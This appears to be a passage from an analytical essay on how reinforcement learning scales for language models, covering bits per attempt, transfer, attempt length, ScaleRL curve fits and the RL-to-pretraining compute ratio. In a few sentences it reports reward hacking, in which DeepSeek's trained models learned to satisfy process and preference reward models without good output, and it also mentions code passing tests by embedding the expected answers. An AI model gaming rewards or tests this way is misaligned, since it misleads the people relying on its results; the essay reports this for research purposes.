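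When each RL attempt is 10,000 tokens long and the reward is pass-or-fail, pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as many bits per token as RL. The ratio is lowest when the pass rate is 50%. At that pass rate, RL would provide more useful information per token if fewer than one in 30,000 of pretraining's bits helped with the task. Nobody knows the real share, and *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) notes that researchers have not measured, in bits, whether RL adds information to a model or mainly reweights what the model can already produce.

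The researcher's main evidence is speed. RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and strong gains sometimes appear after ten, whereas ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing. This comparison favours RL because RL starts from a model that pretraining has already made competent. A fairer test would compare RL with training the same base model on worked solutions. Morris and colleagues did this in their TinyLoRA experiments, and RL did better when the updates were very small.

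The researcher also cites results from imitation, in which a developer samples attempts from the model, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to predict every token in them. The researcher says this works less well than RL, even though it provides feedback on every token. Since the text is the same, the difference must come from the objective.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model wrote the text used for imitation, so the only new information is which attempts passed, and RL has that too. On a given problem, the first update points in the same direction on average under both methods, but they differ in how noisy it is. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, RL leaves the model unchanged, while imitation trains on all 16 and moves the parameters in a direction that depends on chance. If 15 succeed, RL gives the one failure 15 times the weight of each success,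 while imitation discards the failure. The weaker results from imitation suggest that noise matters, but they don't show that most of the bits in pretraining are irrelevant.

The researcher also gives an example from pretraining. When developers sharply reduce the size of each update late in a run, the prediction loss drops quickly, within hundreds to thousands of updates, and then levels off again. On this account, noise had kept the model from making finer improvements, and smaller updates made them possible. RL would have the same effect on one kind of task. If the analogy holds, RL's rapid gains would probably also end once the model has made the improvements that the lower noise allows.

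The researcher concedes that a few bits are enough only when the base model is already close to succeeding. RL could not teach a model English from nothing, and RL agents that learned Atari games from scratch needed vastly more play than a person does. Developers therefore increasingly add "mid-training", which is more next-token prediction on text that resembles the behaviour they want, so that the model sometimes succeeds before RL begins. DeepSeek's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* credits that text with helping the base model produce plausible solutions, which RL could then select from. RL's fast gains are therefore partly due to the compute used before it.

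This explains why the first gains from RL take little compute, but not how much capability the next order of magnitude adds. If a fixed share of pretraining's bits is relevant to a task, accounting for relevance changes the comparison by a constant factor, which shifts the curve on a log scale without changing its slope. The curve for RL could still flatten if RL first makes the improvements that are only a few bits away from the base model and each further gain then needs more bits.

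### Whether scarce bits cost breadth

Ord offers a different explanation for how RL succeeds with so little information. In the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he suggests that a shortage of bits limits how widely a model improves, but that the model can still become very good at whatever it trains on. DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Another DeepMind agent was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 found abilities that surprised the models' developers. Ord expects RL to produce far fewer such surprises.

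If he is right, RL has a shallower slope on broad measures of capability than on the tasks it trains. Suppose an index averages 100 areas, RL covers ten of them and nothing transfers to the rest. For each order of magnitude of compute, the index rises a tenth as much as the scores in the ten trained areas. If the developer instead divides the same compute among all 100 areas, each gets a tenth as much as each of the ten did before. Reaching a given score in an area then takes ten times as much total compute, but this factor is constant, so the index rises at the full rate per order of magnitude. This assumes that the developer can create good training tasks in every area.

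DeepSeek's scores at successive stages of training give some evidence about transfer. For the final version of R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning, then ran RL aimed at reasoning. After another round of supervised training, it ran RL on a mixture of reasoning and general requests, using a reward model to score answers to the general ones. In the table, MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions on many subjects, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and the last two benchmarks use another model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

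| Benchmark | Before reasoning RL | After reasoning RL | Before mixed RL | After mixed RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| IF-Eval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Reasoning RL raised the MMLU-Pro score by almost ten points, so its benefits extended well beyond competition mathematics. It barely changed the IF-Eval score and lowered the ArenaHard score. Scores on open-ended requests rose sharply only in the mixed stage, when DeepSeek rewarded good answers to them. The company also did little RL on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. *DeepSeek-R1* reports no huge improvement in that area over DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model.

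The benefits of RL therefore seem to transfer between tasks that need careful reasoning, and much less to other tasks. Even among reasoning tasks, transfer is unreliable. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics raised one model's single-attempt success at planning and lowered another's. These results all come from single training runs, so they don't show whether transfer weakens as RL compute grows.

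The researcher who made the signal-to-noise argument doubts that pretraining generalises any further than RL does. In their view, pretrained models look general because their training text contains so many different tasks that they are rarely given a completely new one. If so, RL could gain breadth in the same way if it used a much wider range of training tasks.

A small update may even help a model generalise to new problems of the same type, because it has no room to memorise thousands of answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to compress what RL changed into a few numbers, which lets it calculate limits on how much worse a trained model can do on new problems than on its training problems. These limits hold only when the new problems come from the same source as the training problems, so a good limit for mathematics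 does not apply to writing.

### Why a constant inefficiency cannot flatten the curve

Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of the number of bits B that a model receives, and that each unit of compute C provides e bits:

capability = a log B = a log(eC) = a log C + a log e

The slope is a and does not depend on e. If RL provides one ten-thousandth as many bits per unit of compute as pretraining, its curve lies four orders of magnitude to the right but rises just as steeply. The commenter who estimated RL's exponent at 1.5 to 2 raised this objection to Ord's essay. Ord replied that he meant to draw a qualitative connection between two large inefficiencies, and agreed that the bit count did not have quite the right shape to explain the slope. In the November version, he still writes that the poor scaling "fits with" RL's information inefficiency.

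The slope falls only if e shrinks as training continues, and the commenter gave several ways this could happen. Verdicts become less informative as accuracy approaches 100%, though harder tasks would help and pretraining may have a similar problem. The model may also overfit to its training problems, making later bits less relevant to the benchmark, though more varied data would reduce this. The clearest case was that attempts get longer while each still provides only one verdict.

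Let the length of an attempt after n training steps be proportional to n^g, with the same number of attempts in every step. The cost of a step is then also proportional to n^g, and adding up the steps gives

C ∝ n^(g + 1), so n ∝ C^(1/(g + 1))

If capability rises as a log n, it rises as a/(g + 1) × log C, so growth in length divides the slope by g + 1.

| g | Compute for ten times as many steps | Slope compared with constant length |
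|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10x | 100% |
| 0.5 | 32x | 67% |
| 1 | 100x | 50% |
| 2 | 1,000x | 33% |

If length were the only cause, g would have to be 2 to match Ord's estimate that RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining. The commenter's range of 1.5 to 2 corresponds to g between 0.5 and 1. For DeepSeek, Ord assumed g = 1. That value would account for the whole difference between the slopes of RL and inference on OpenAI's charts, but not for the factor of 1.5 between inference and pretraining.

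### How much longer attempts cost DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chart shows the length of attempts growing from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 training steps, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as single updates of the model. Each step used 512 attempts, so the length grew by about one token for every 500 attempts. Ord mistook the steps for episodes and so put the growth at about one token per episode. The mistake doesn't affect his derivation, because the number of attempts per step stayed the same.

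The starting length matters more. Ord's calculation treats length as proportional to the number of steps, but the attempts were already 500 tokens long at the beginning. If length rose in a straight line from 500 to 9,000 over 8,000 steps, the totals are:

| Steps | Length of an attempt | Tokens written so far | Increase for ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 585 | 22 million | |
| 800 | 1,350 | 380 million | 17x |
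| 8,000 | 9,000 | 19 billion | 51x |

Going from 80 to 800 steps took 17 times as many tokens, which lowers the slope to 81% of its value at constant length. Going from 800 to 8,000 took 51 times as many and lowers it to 58%. With g = 1 and no starting length, both increases would be 100x, which would halve the slope, so halving slightly overstates the effect even for this run. These figures assume that every token takes the same compute. Tokens late in a long attempt take more, so the true slope would be a little lower.

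The commenter suggested controlling the length of attempts to avoid the loss. That would make the curve steeper, but it would not always save compute. If DeepSeek had used 9,000-token attempts from the start, it would have generated 37 billion tokens in 8,000 steps, almost twice as many as in the table. The curve would have been steeper only because the early steps would have used more compute. Keeping attempts short would save compute, but it could limit the model's performance. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 steps, both accuracy and average length jumped.

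In other runs, attempts stopped getting longer. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of efforts to reproduce the model, reports that attempts levelled off at about 9,000 tokens in the Light-R1 project and about 5,000 in the DAPO project, both well below their maximum lengths. From then on g was zero, so growth in length no longer reduced the slope. In *Rank-R1* (2025), where a model learned to rank documents by relevance to a query, rewards rose steadily but attempts did not get noticeably longer. The paper suggests that the task may be too simple to need long reasoning.

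Longer attempts can also bring no benefit. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes directly rewarding longer responses to encourage better reasoning about images. Responses grew much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. So g depends on the task and the training method, and a value measured in one run cannot predict the slope of RL in general.

Attempts can keep getting longer from one model to the next, even if their length levels off within each run, because developers are moving to longer tasks. Going from 10,000-token reasoning problems to million-token agentic tasks makes each attempt 100 times as long. If the developer also increases RL compute 10,000-fold, the model gets only 100 times as many verdicts, the same loss as with g = 1. In the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who points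 out that a model learning to manage month-long projects would receive one bit per month. However, the number of verdicts doesn't measure how much capability the model gains from each one. A model that can finish a month-long project is more capable than one that can solve a short equation, and short tasks may not be able to teach it the necessary skills.

### Getting more feedback from an attempt

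A single pass-or-fail verdict provides at most one bit, but developers can use other kinds of feedback. The table gives the most bits that a 10,000-token attempt could provide under several of them. The last row assumes that each reasoning step is equally likely to be right or wrong, regardless of the other steps.

| Feedback | Bits per attempt | Pretraining's 3 bits per token as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
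| Pass or fail, at a pass rate of 1% | 0.081 | 370,000x |
| Pass or fail, at a pass rate of 50% | 1 | 30,000x |
| Partial credit with ten equally likely scores | 3.3 | 9,000x |
| A separate verdict on each of 50 steps | 50 | 600x |

Multiplying the feedback by a constant offsets the capability curve without changing its slope. Longer attempts reduce the slope, and only feedback that grows with the length of the attempt can prevent this. Verdicts on individual steps provide such feedback, because an attempt twice as long has about twice as many steps to judge. Partial credit works much less well, since each extra bit of feedback requires twice as many equally likely scores.

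Choosing problems of the right difficulty moves training from the first row to the second, which provides 12 times as much information per attempt. This requires a large supply of problems and regular checks of how often the model solves them. It also helps little when the aim is reliability. Ord points out that many practical uses need success rates above 99%, and at 99% a verdict provides only 0.081 bits, the same as at 1%. Training on shorter tasks that the model has already mastered also provides little information per attempt.

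Self-play automatically keeps the difficulty right. A program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games however strong it becomes, and Patel thinks this helps to explain why self-play has been so productive in RL. However, each game still produces only a single result. Self-play also needs a contest with a clear winner, and tasks such as fixing code or writing a report have no natural opponent.

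Partial credit is easy to calculate for some tasks, such as writing a program that must pass many tests. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory provide 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. The scores also have to reflect real progress. A program that passes nine of ten tests because it contains the expected answers gets a high score for a useless approach.

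The feedback in the last row comes from process reward models, separate models that judge each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek tried them early in developing R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company gave them up because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that they led to reward hacking, in which the trained model learns to produce text that scores well without being good. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

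DeepSeek had similar trouble with the reward model it used for general requests. It included preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the mixed stage, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. This is a serious obstacle to scaling, because ten times as much RL needs a reward that remains reliable under ten times as much optimization. Checks against a known answer have done this better than learned judges. Writing has no such check, and DeepSeek describes scaling up RL on such tasks as an open problem.

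A value function predicts how likely a partly finished attempt is to succeed. If the prediction falls from 80% to 20% after one step, training can penalize that step instead of the whole attempt. Patel adds that a good prediction could save compute, since the model would not need to finish every attempt. But a value function learns from the same final verdicts as the rest of RL, so it helps the model use those bits without adding new ones. It is also usually a network about as large as the model being trained. DeepSeek considers this prediction inherently difficult when the only reward comes at the end. Group Relative Policy Optimization needs no value function because it compares attempts at the same problem. The researcher who made the signal-to-noise argument reports that value functions worked well for game-playing agents but have generally done worse than this simpler method in language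 models.

Tree search gets information about individual steps by branching. Suppose the model writes the first 5,000 tokens of a solution and then finishes it in eight different ways, using another 5,000 tokens each time. If six succeed, the shared first half looks promising. The eight results take 45,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 for eight separate attempts. That saving is less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the gaps in the table. DeepSeek tried a form of tree search but gave it up, partly because it could not train a good enough value model to guide the search. *DeepSearch* (2025) later used tree search during RL on mathematics and gave each node of the tree its own advantage. It tested the components of its method by adding them one at a time, and concludes that systematic search and finer credit for individual steps are both essential to get the most from search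 during RL.

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one, which gives much denser feedback. In the on-policy version, the smaller model generates its own attempts and the stronger model scores each token by the probability it would have given that token, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens gets 10,000 scores. The simpler version trains the smaller model on text generated by the stronger one. DeepSeek did this with R1's reasoning, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the resulting models did better than small models given the same RL directly. One with 32 billion parameters outperformed o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, on coding and mathematics.

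Both versions keep the feedback per token constant as attempts get longer, so they could avoid the loss of slope that longer attempts cause. They can also make capable small models much cheaper to train, but they need a teacher that is already better at the task. A developer that wants to surpass the best existing model therefore has to get the new ability another way, often through RL with sparse rewards.

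## Scaling curves measured in controlled reinforcement learning experiments

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports RL curves along with the data, the algorithm and the length of the attempts behind them, details that OpenAI's training charts leave out. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most of the experiments compared ways of training a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it on a model of that size for 100,000 GPU-hours.

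The model made several passes over Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 of the problems for testing. After every 100 updates, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and its average pass rate gave one point on the curve.

### The fitted formula

Khatri and colleagues describe each run with an S-shaped curve, known as a log-sigmoid law:

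R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL. The other four numbers stay fixed within a run:

- R0 is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the asymptote, so A − R0 is the most that the run can ever gain.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. Doubling Cmid moves the whole curve to the right by a factor of two, which makes it an offset.
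- B sets how sharply the curve rises around Cmid.

The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and does not yet follow the curve.

In the main test of the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and the model's later pass rates closely followed the predicted curve. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the same points, predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, while the real curve was levelling off near 65%. However, according to the fitted values (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, Cmid = 10,909), 93% of the total gain came in the first half of the run and less than 5% in the second. The test therefore shows that the formula can predict where a run levels off, but it is weak evidence that the formula can predict large further gains.

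### The steepest tenfold increase

Ord's argument concerns the gain per order of magnitude, which follows from the formula. Let s be the share of the total gain that the model has already made:

s = (R − R0) / (A − R0) = 1 / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Differentiating R with respect to log₁₀ C gives

slope = ln 10 × B × (A − R0) × s(1 − s)

The product s(1 − s) is largest when s is one half, where it equals one quarter. The curve is therefore steepest at C = Cmid, and its slope there is

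(ln 10 / 4) × B × (A − R0) ≈ 0.58 × B × (A − R0)

For the standard ScaleRL run, Khatri and colleagues give A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and Cmid = 2,542. At its steepest, the fitted curve rises at a rate of about 1.1 times the run's total gain per tenfold increase in compute. It cannot hold that slope over a full tenfold increase, because no run can gain more than its total. The table shows three points on the curve, starting with the tenfold increase that gives the largest gain, which is centred on Cmid.

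| GPU-hours | Share of total gain made | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 10% | |
| 8,000 | 90% | 80% |
| 80,000 | 99.9% | 10% |

The first row lies below the range used for fitting, and the last is an extrapolation. Even so, nearly all of this run's eventual gain comes from about one and a half orders of magnitude of compute. At high compute, each tenfold increase divides the remaining gap by 10^B, or about 80.

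### Choices that raised the ceiling

Two changes to the original training method moved the asymptote substantially. One was the loss, the formula that turns rewards into updates. Attempts often come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being updated, and losses correct for this in different ways. With DAPO, an existing loss, the model stops learning from some tokens once their probability has moved past a limit. With CISPO, the model keeps learning from such tokens, but their weight is capped. CISPO reached a much higher asymptote than DAPO. GSPO, a third loss, did too, but training with it sometimes became unstable partway through a run.

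The other change was to use 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer, which raised the fitted asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. The program that generates the attempts and the program that trains on them calculate slightly different token probabilities for the same model, and the higher precision reduces this mismatch.

Other choices, including how to average the loss over attempts, how to normalise advantages and whether to penalise long answers, mainly changed how quickly a run approached its asymptote. Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about PipelineRL, which immediately sends each update to the chips that generate attempts. In the main text they say it improves efficiency and reaches a similar asymptote, but in the appendix they say it also shifts the asymptote.

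The large changes in the asymptote also come from short runs. Most of the early comparisons lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, partly because the original method became unstable after that, so their asymptotes are extrapolations. Khatri and colleagues later removed one component at a time from the finished recipe and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The asymptotes differed by no more than about 0.02, which is also the margin of error they estimated from three repeated runs. When the curves were fitted with a common asymptote, B was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO. Better precision and a better loss had substantially raised the asymptote of a weak recipe, but neither raised that of a good recipe by much on the 8-billion-parameter model, though the precision fix still helped on a larger model.

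Whether a change improves efficiency or the asymptote matters less for Ord's comparison than for choosing a recipe, because the curve's steepest slope is proportional to both B and A − R0. If a run starts at a pass rate of 30%, raising its asymptote from 52% to 61% increases the total gain from 22 to 31 points and makes every part of the curve 41% steeper, with B and Cmid unchanged.

### What a steeper curve means for Ord's ratio

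Epoch AI cites these experiments to challenge Ord's estimate, noting that ScaleRL has more than twice the slope of an older recipe. Doubling RL's slope on OpenAI's charts would make it match the slope for inference, so a gain that took 10,000 times as much RL compute would take 100 times as much. The increase in RL compute needed to match a 100x increase in pretraining compute would fall from Ord's estimate of 1,000,000x to 1,000x.

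That is good evidence that the slope depends on the algorithm, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's slope has doubled since o1, because OpenAI has not described the algorithm it used, which may already have been better than the older public recipes. Khatri and colleagues also ran those recipes in their own setup. Some of ScaleRL's advantage is that it remains stable, whereas their version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many attempts reached the length limit.

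The curves also differ in shape, with ScaleRL's rising faster than o1's and then levelling off, while OpenAI's models improved more slowly over a much wider range of compute. If the standard ScaleRL run started at a pass rate of 30%, its best tenfold increase in compute would add about 25 points and the next would add 3. The o1 chart shows a gain of about 16.5 points for each of two tenfold increases, and the o3 chart keeps rising over four.

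A likely reason is that Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the training problems fixed within each run. A developer that multiplies its RL budget by 1,000 will change much more than the number of updates. It can write new problems, allow longer attempts or start from a better base model. Each change starts a new curve with a different asymptote, and the developer's progress follows the highest curve at each budget.

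| ScaleRL run | A | B | Cmid, in GPU-hours | Share of total gain in the best tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 80% |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 80% |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 75% |
| Larger model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 74% |
| Mathematics and code, code score only | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | 56% |

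Based on the fitted values, the run with longer attempts would improve more slowly than the standard run at first but eventually overtake it. If both started at 30%, the run with longer attempts would reach 36% after 5,000 hours, compared with 54% for the standard run. The curves would cross at about 35,000 hours, and after 100,000 hours the run with longer attempts would lead by 3 points. A developer comparing the two at a small budget would pick the standard run, which has the lower ceiling.

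This makes B a poor guide to the slope Ord cares about. Over many orders of magnitude, the gain per tenfold increase in compute depends on how often developers find ways to raise A and how much extra compute each one takes. The ScaleRL experiments identify several ways to raise A, but they test too few of them at too few compute budgets to measure the slope over that range.

### Larger models and unfamiliar tests

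The largest rise in the asymptote came from a different base model, Llama 4 Scout. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (17 billion) for each token. Its asymptote was 0.710, compared with 0.645 for the best 8-billion-parameter runs. Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. According to the fitted curves, no amount of RL under those recipes would have let the smaller model catch up.

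The comparison does not show how much compute the improvement required, because Scout differs from the smaller model in architecture and pretraining as well as size, and the GPU-hours on the chart cover only RL.

The formula was also fitted to results on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier. Results on the 2024 AIME broadly followed the same trend, but in runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the held-out pass rate kept rising. A curve fitted to the held-out pass rate can therefore overstate how much general ability a run is adding.

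The experiments used modest compute by the standards of leading developers. The longest run took as many GPU-hours as Khatri and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained with RL alone, though DeepSeek used an older type of chip. They note that OpenAI and xAI had each increased RL compute by about ten times or more from one model to the next.

### When different laws fit the same points

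A simpler alternative to the S-curve is a log-linear law, under which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. Both laws fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to step 350, which brought total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps.

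The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run flattened, and the S-curve gave better predictions for it on several benchmarks and on average. Predictions of average scores and of mathematics scores remained good up to about twice the original compute, while those for coding and planning were less reliable. This was a harder test than the one by Khatri and colleagues, who used only problems like those in training.

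Cheng and colleagues also explain why both laws fit. In their theory, RL raises the probability of choosing a strategy that works. For a simplified case with a single training problem, they prove that either law approximates the resulting curve over a limited range. The error bound stays below 1% as long as that probability rises by no more than 30 percentage points. A good fit over such a range cannot show whether the curve will later plateau.

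The table extrapolates three scaling laws from the same two points. The first column uses ScaleRL's standard values and assumes a starting pass rate of 30%, with compute measured in multiples of Cmid. The last column assumes that the error rate falls by the same proportion with each doubling of compute.

| Compute | Log-sigmoid | Log-linear | Power law in the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
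| 2 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 63.5% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 60.6% | 75.5% | 70.1% |
| 100 | 61.0% | 105% | 83.6% |

A log-linear law cannot hold forever, since it eventually predicts pass rates above 100%. The other two laws remain possible, and their predictions differ by 23 percentage points after two orders of magnitude. Cheng and colleagues' successful predictions covered a doubling, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, while Ord's argument concerns increases of three to six orders of magnitude.

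Cheng and colleagues cite an April 2026 announcement in which Meta AI reported that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. If attempts became longer during training, later steps would have used more compute, and the slope against compute would be shallower than the slope against steps.

The power law in the last column has the form used by Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and fitted

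log(error rate) = −k log C + E

where k and E depend on the model's size. The same form fitted a range of Llama 3 models. Larger models had a higher k, so each tenfold increase in RL compute removed a larger share of their errors. The advantage levelled off, however. Beyond 32 billion parameters k rose little, and at small budgets the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one because the same compute paid for more updates.

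Tan and colleagues also tested how many times the same problems can be reused before performance suffers. With the total amount of training held constant, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each 100 times led to overfitting. Weak transfer to other subjects was a greater limitation than data reuse. Training on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics benchmarks but barely helped with code or science, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles after this training.

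### Pretraining and RL on the same chess puzzles

None of these studies varied pretraining in a controlled way, so they cannot compare its slope with RL's. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied both pretraining and RL and measured the results on the same tasks. They used chess because doing this with the largest language models would be too expensive.

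The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games. They then used supervised training to teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used RL to train the models on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was correct. They ran RL on four sizes of model, each taken from several stages of pretraining, for a total of 36 combinations.

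Over the range they tested, the pass rate after RL followed a log-linear law:

R = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ Cref)

Here C is RL compute and Cref is a fixed reference amount. The first term, f(L), is the pass rate at Cref for a model whose prediction loss after pretraining is L. Models with a lower loss ended with higher pass rates, and pass rate tracked loss more closely as RL compute grew.

The second term, g, matters more for Ord's argument because it is the slope of the RL scaling curve. It rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, while model size had a smaller effect. Longer pretraining therefore increased the gain from each later order of magnitude of RL compute. If large language models behave the same way, a slope measured on o1 would be too low for a later model with better pretraining.

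Shen and colleagues used the fitted law to find the best way to divide a fixed budget between the two stages. For the models and budgets on the best overall curve, RL's share rose from about 20% with 50 million parameters to 28% with 680 million. These shares imply a ratio between the slopes. At the best split, one more FLOP must add the same amount to the pass rate in either stage. What it adds is proportional to the stage's slope divided by the compute already spent there, so

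RL slope / pretraining slope = RL compute / pretraining compute

With 20% of the budget in RL, the ratio is 20/80, or 0.25. With 28%, it is 28/72, or 0.39. So an order of magnitude of RL compute was worth between a quarter and two-fifths of an order of magnitude of pretraining. Ord's estimate of one third, which he reached through inference compute and quite different evidence, lies in this range.

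The agreement could easily be a coincidence. These models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens and were pretrained only on chess, so all of their pretraining data was relevant to the puzzles. The best splits also come from extrapolating the fitted law. Shen and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as predictions for language models. The trend also fits poorly with Ord's argument, because RL's share rose with the total budget, which means its slope was catching up with pretraining's.

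The result also depends on the measure. Pass@16 stayed almost flat during RL for all but the smallest model, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise it. On hard puzzles, RL made the model more likely to choose some correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

A smaller experiment in mathematics supports the link between pretraining and RL. Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens and ran RL from 14 points during pretraining. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores after RL and a steeper RL slope. They did not work out the best split of compute for mathematics, so the ratio of slopes comes from chess alone.

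### Compute needed for deeper reasoning

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more RL a model needs as problems get harder, whereas the ScaleRL and chess experiments measured pass rates on fixed sets of problems. Their program, ScaleLogic, generates puzzles that each contain a list of facts and rules and several candidate conclusions, only one of which follows. The depth D is the number of layers of reasoning in the proof. In the simplest puzzles, every rule has the form "if A, then B". More expressive versions add "and", "not", "or" and rules that apply to everyone.

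For each depth, the researchers counted the training steps T that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy. The results closely fitted a power law:

T ∝ D^γ

The exponent γ rose from 1.05 for the simplest logic to 2.60 for the most expressive.

| Logic | γ | Extra steps to double the depth | Extra depth from ten times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication only | 1.05 | 2.1x | 9.0x |
| All operators | 2.60 | 6.1x | 2.4x |

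In the range tested, each tenfold increase in RL training multiplies the depth a model can handle by the same factor, with no plateau. The model's pass rate at any one depth, however, would level off. Similarly, RL could produce smaller and smaller gains on a fixed benchmark while still lengthening the tasks a model can complete.

The paper's abstract describes T as compute, but T counts steps, and deeper proofs probably take more tokens to write. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to depth, compute grows as D^(γ + 1), and ten times the compute would multiply depth by 3.1 in the simplest logic and by 1.9 in the most expressive.

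The exponents also depend on how training is organised. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of power law with several RL methods, and a curriculum made training substantially more efficient. ScaleLogic can generate unlimited new puzzles, so the model did not have to train repeatedly on a fixed set, unlike in the ScaleRL runs.

The kind of puzzle also affected transfer. Training on the most expressive logic raised average accuracy on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks by up to 10.66 points, and scores kept rising as training continued, whereas with simpler logic they levelled off early. A developer who saw only the simpler runs could have concluded that more RL would not help, when RL on more varied problems would have raised scores further.

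## Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

A shallow slope matters little to a developer while RL is a small part of training. In Ord's example, raising RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increased total training compute by only about 9%. If RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the pretraining amount.

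In general, if RL compute is a fraction r of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute compared with pretraining | Total training compute after ten times as much RL |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.009x |
| 1% | 1.09x |
| 10% | 1.8x |
| 100% (parity) | 5.5x |
| 1,000% | 9.2x |

If RL's slope is constant, the developer gets the same capability gain in every row. The compute needed for that gain rises from less than 1% of the training budget to several times that budget.

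Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had multiplied RL compute by about a million while at most doubling total training compute. He writes that the next millionfold increase would multiply the total by a million. Starting from equal amounts of RL and pretraining compute, the correct figure is about 500,000, but neither increase is feasible. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 GWh of electricity to train Grok 4. A run 500,000 times as large would use about five years of the world's electricity production, and Ord also gives a figure of five years.

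### Estimates and disclosures by model

Few developers publish how much compute they use for RL. The clearest disclosure of 2026 is *Introducing Composer 1.5* by Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding models. The table lists this disclosure with earlier figures, most of which are estimates.

| Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | under 0.01% | Epoch AI's estimate |
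| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10^23 FLOP | under 1% | Epoch AI's estimate, from Nvidia's GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 20% | Epoch AI's estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 10 times o1 | undisclosed | OpenAI's chart |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 10 times Grok 3 | about 100% | xAI's statement and chart |
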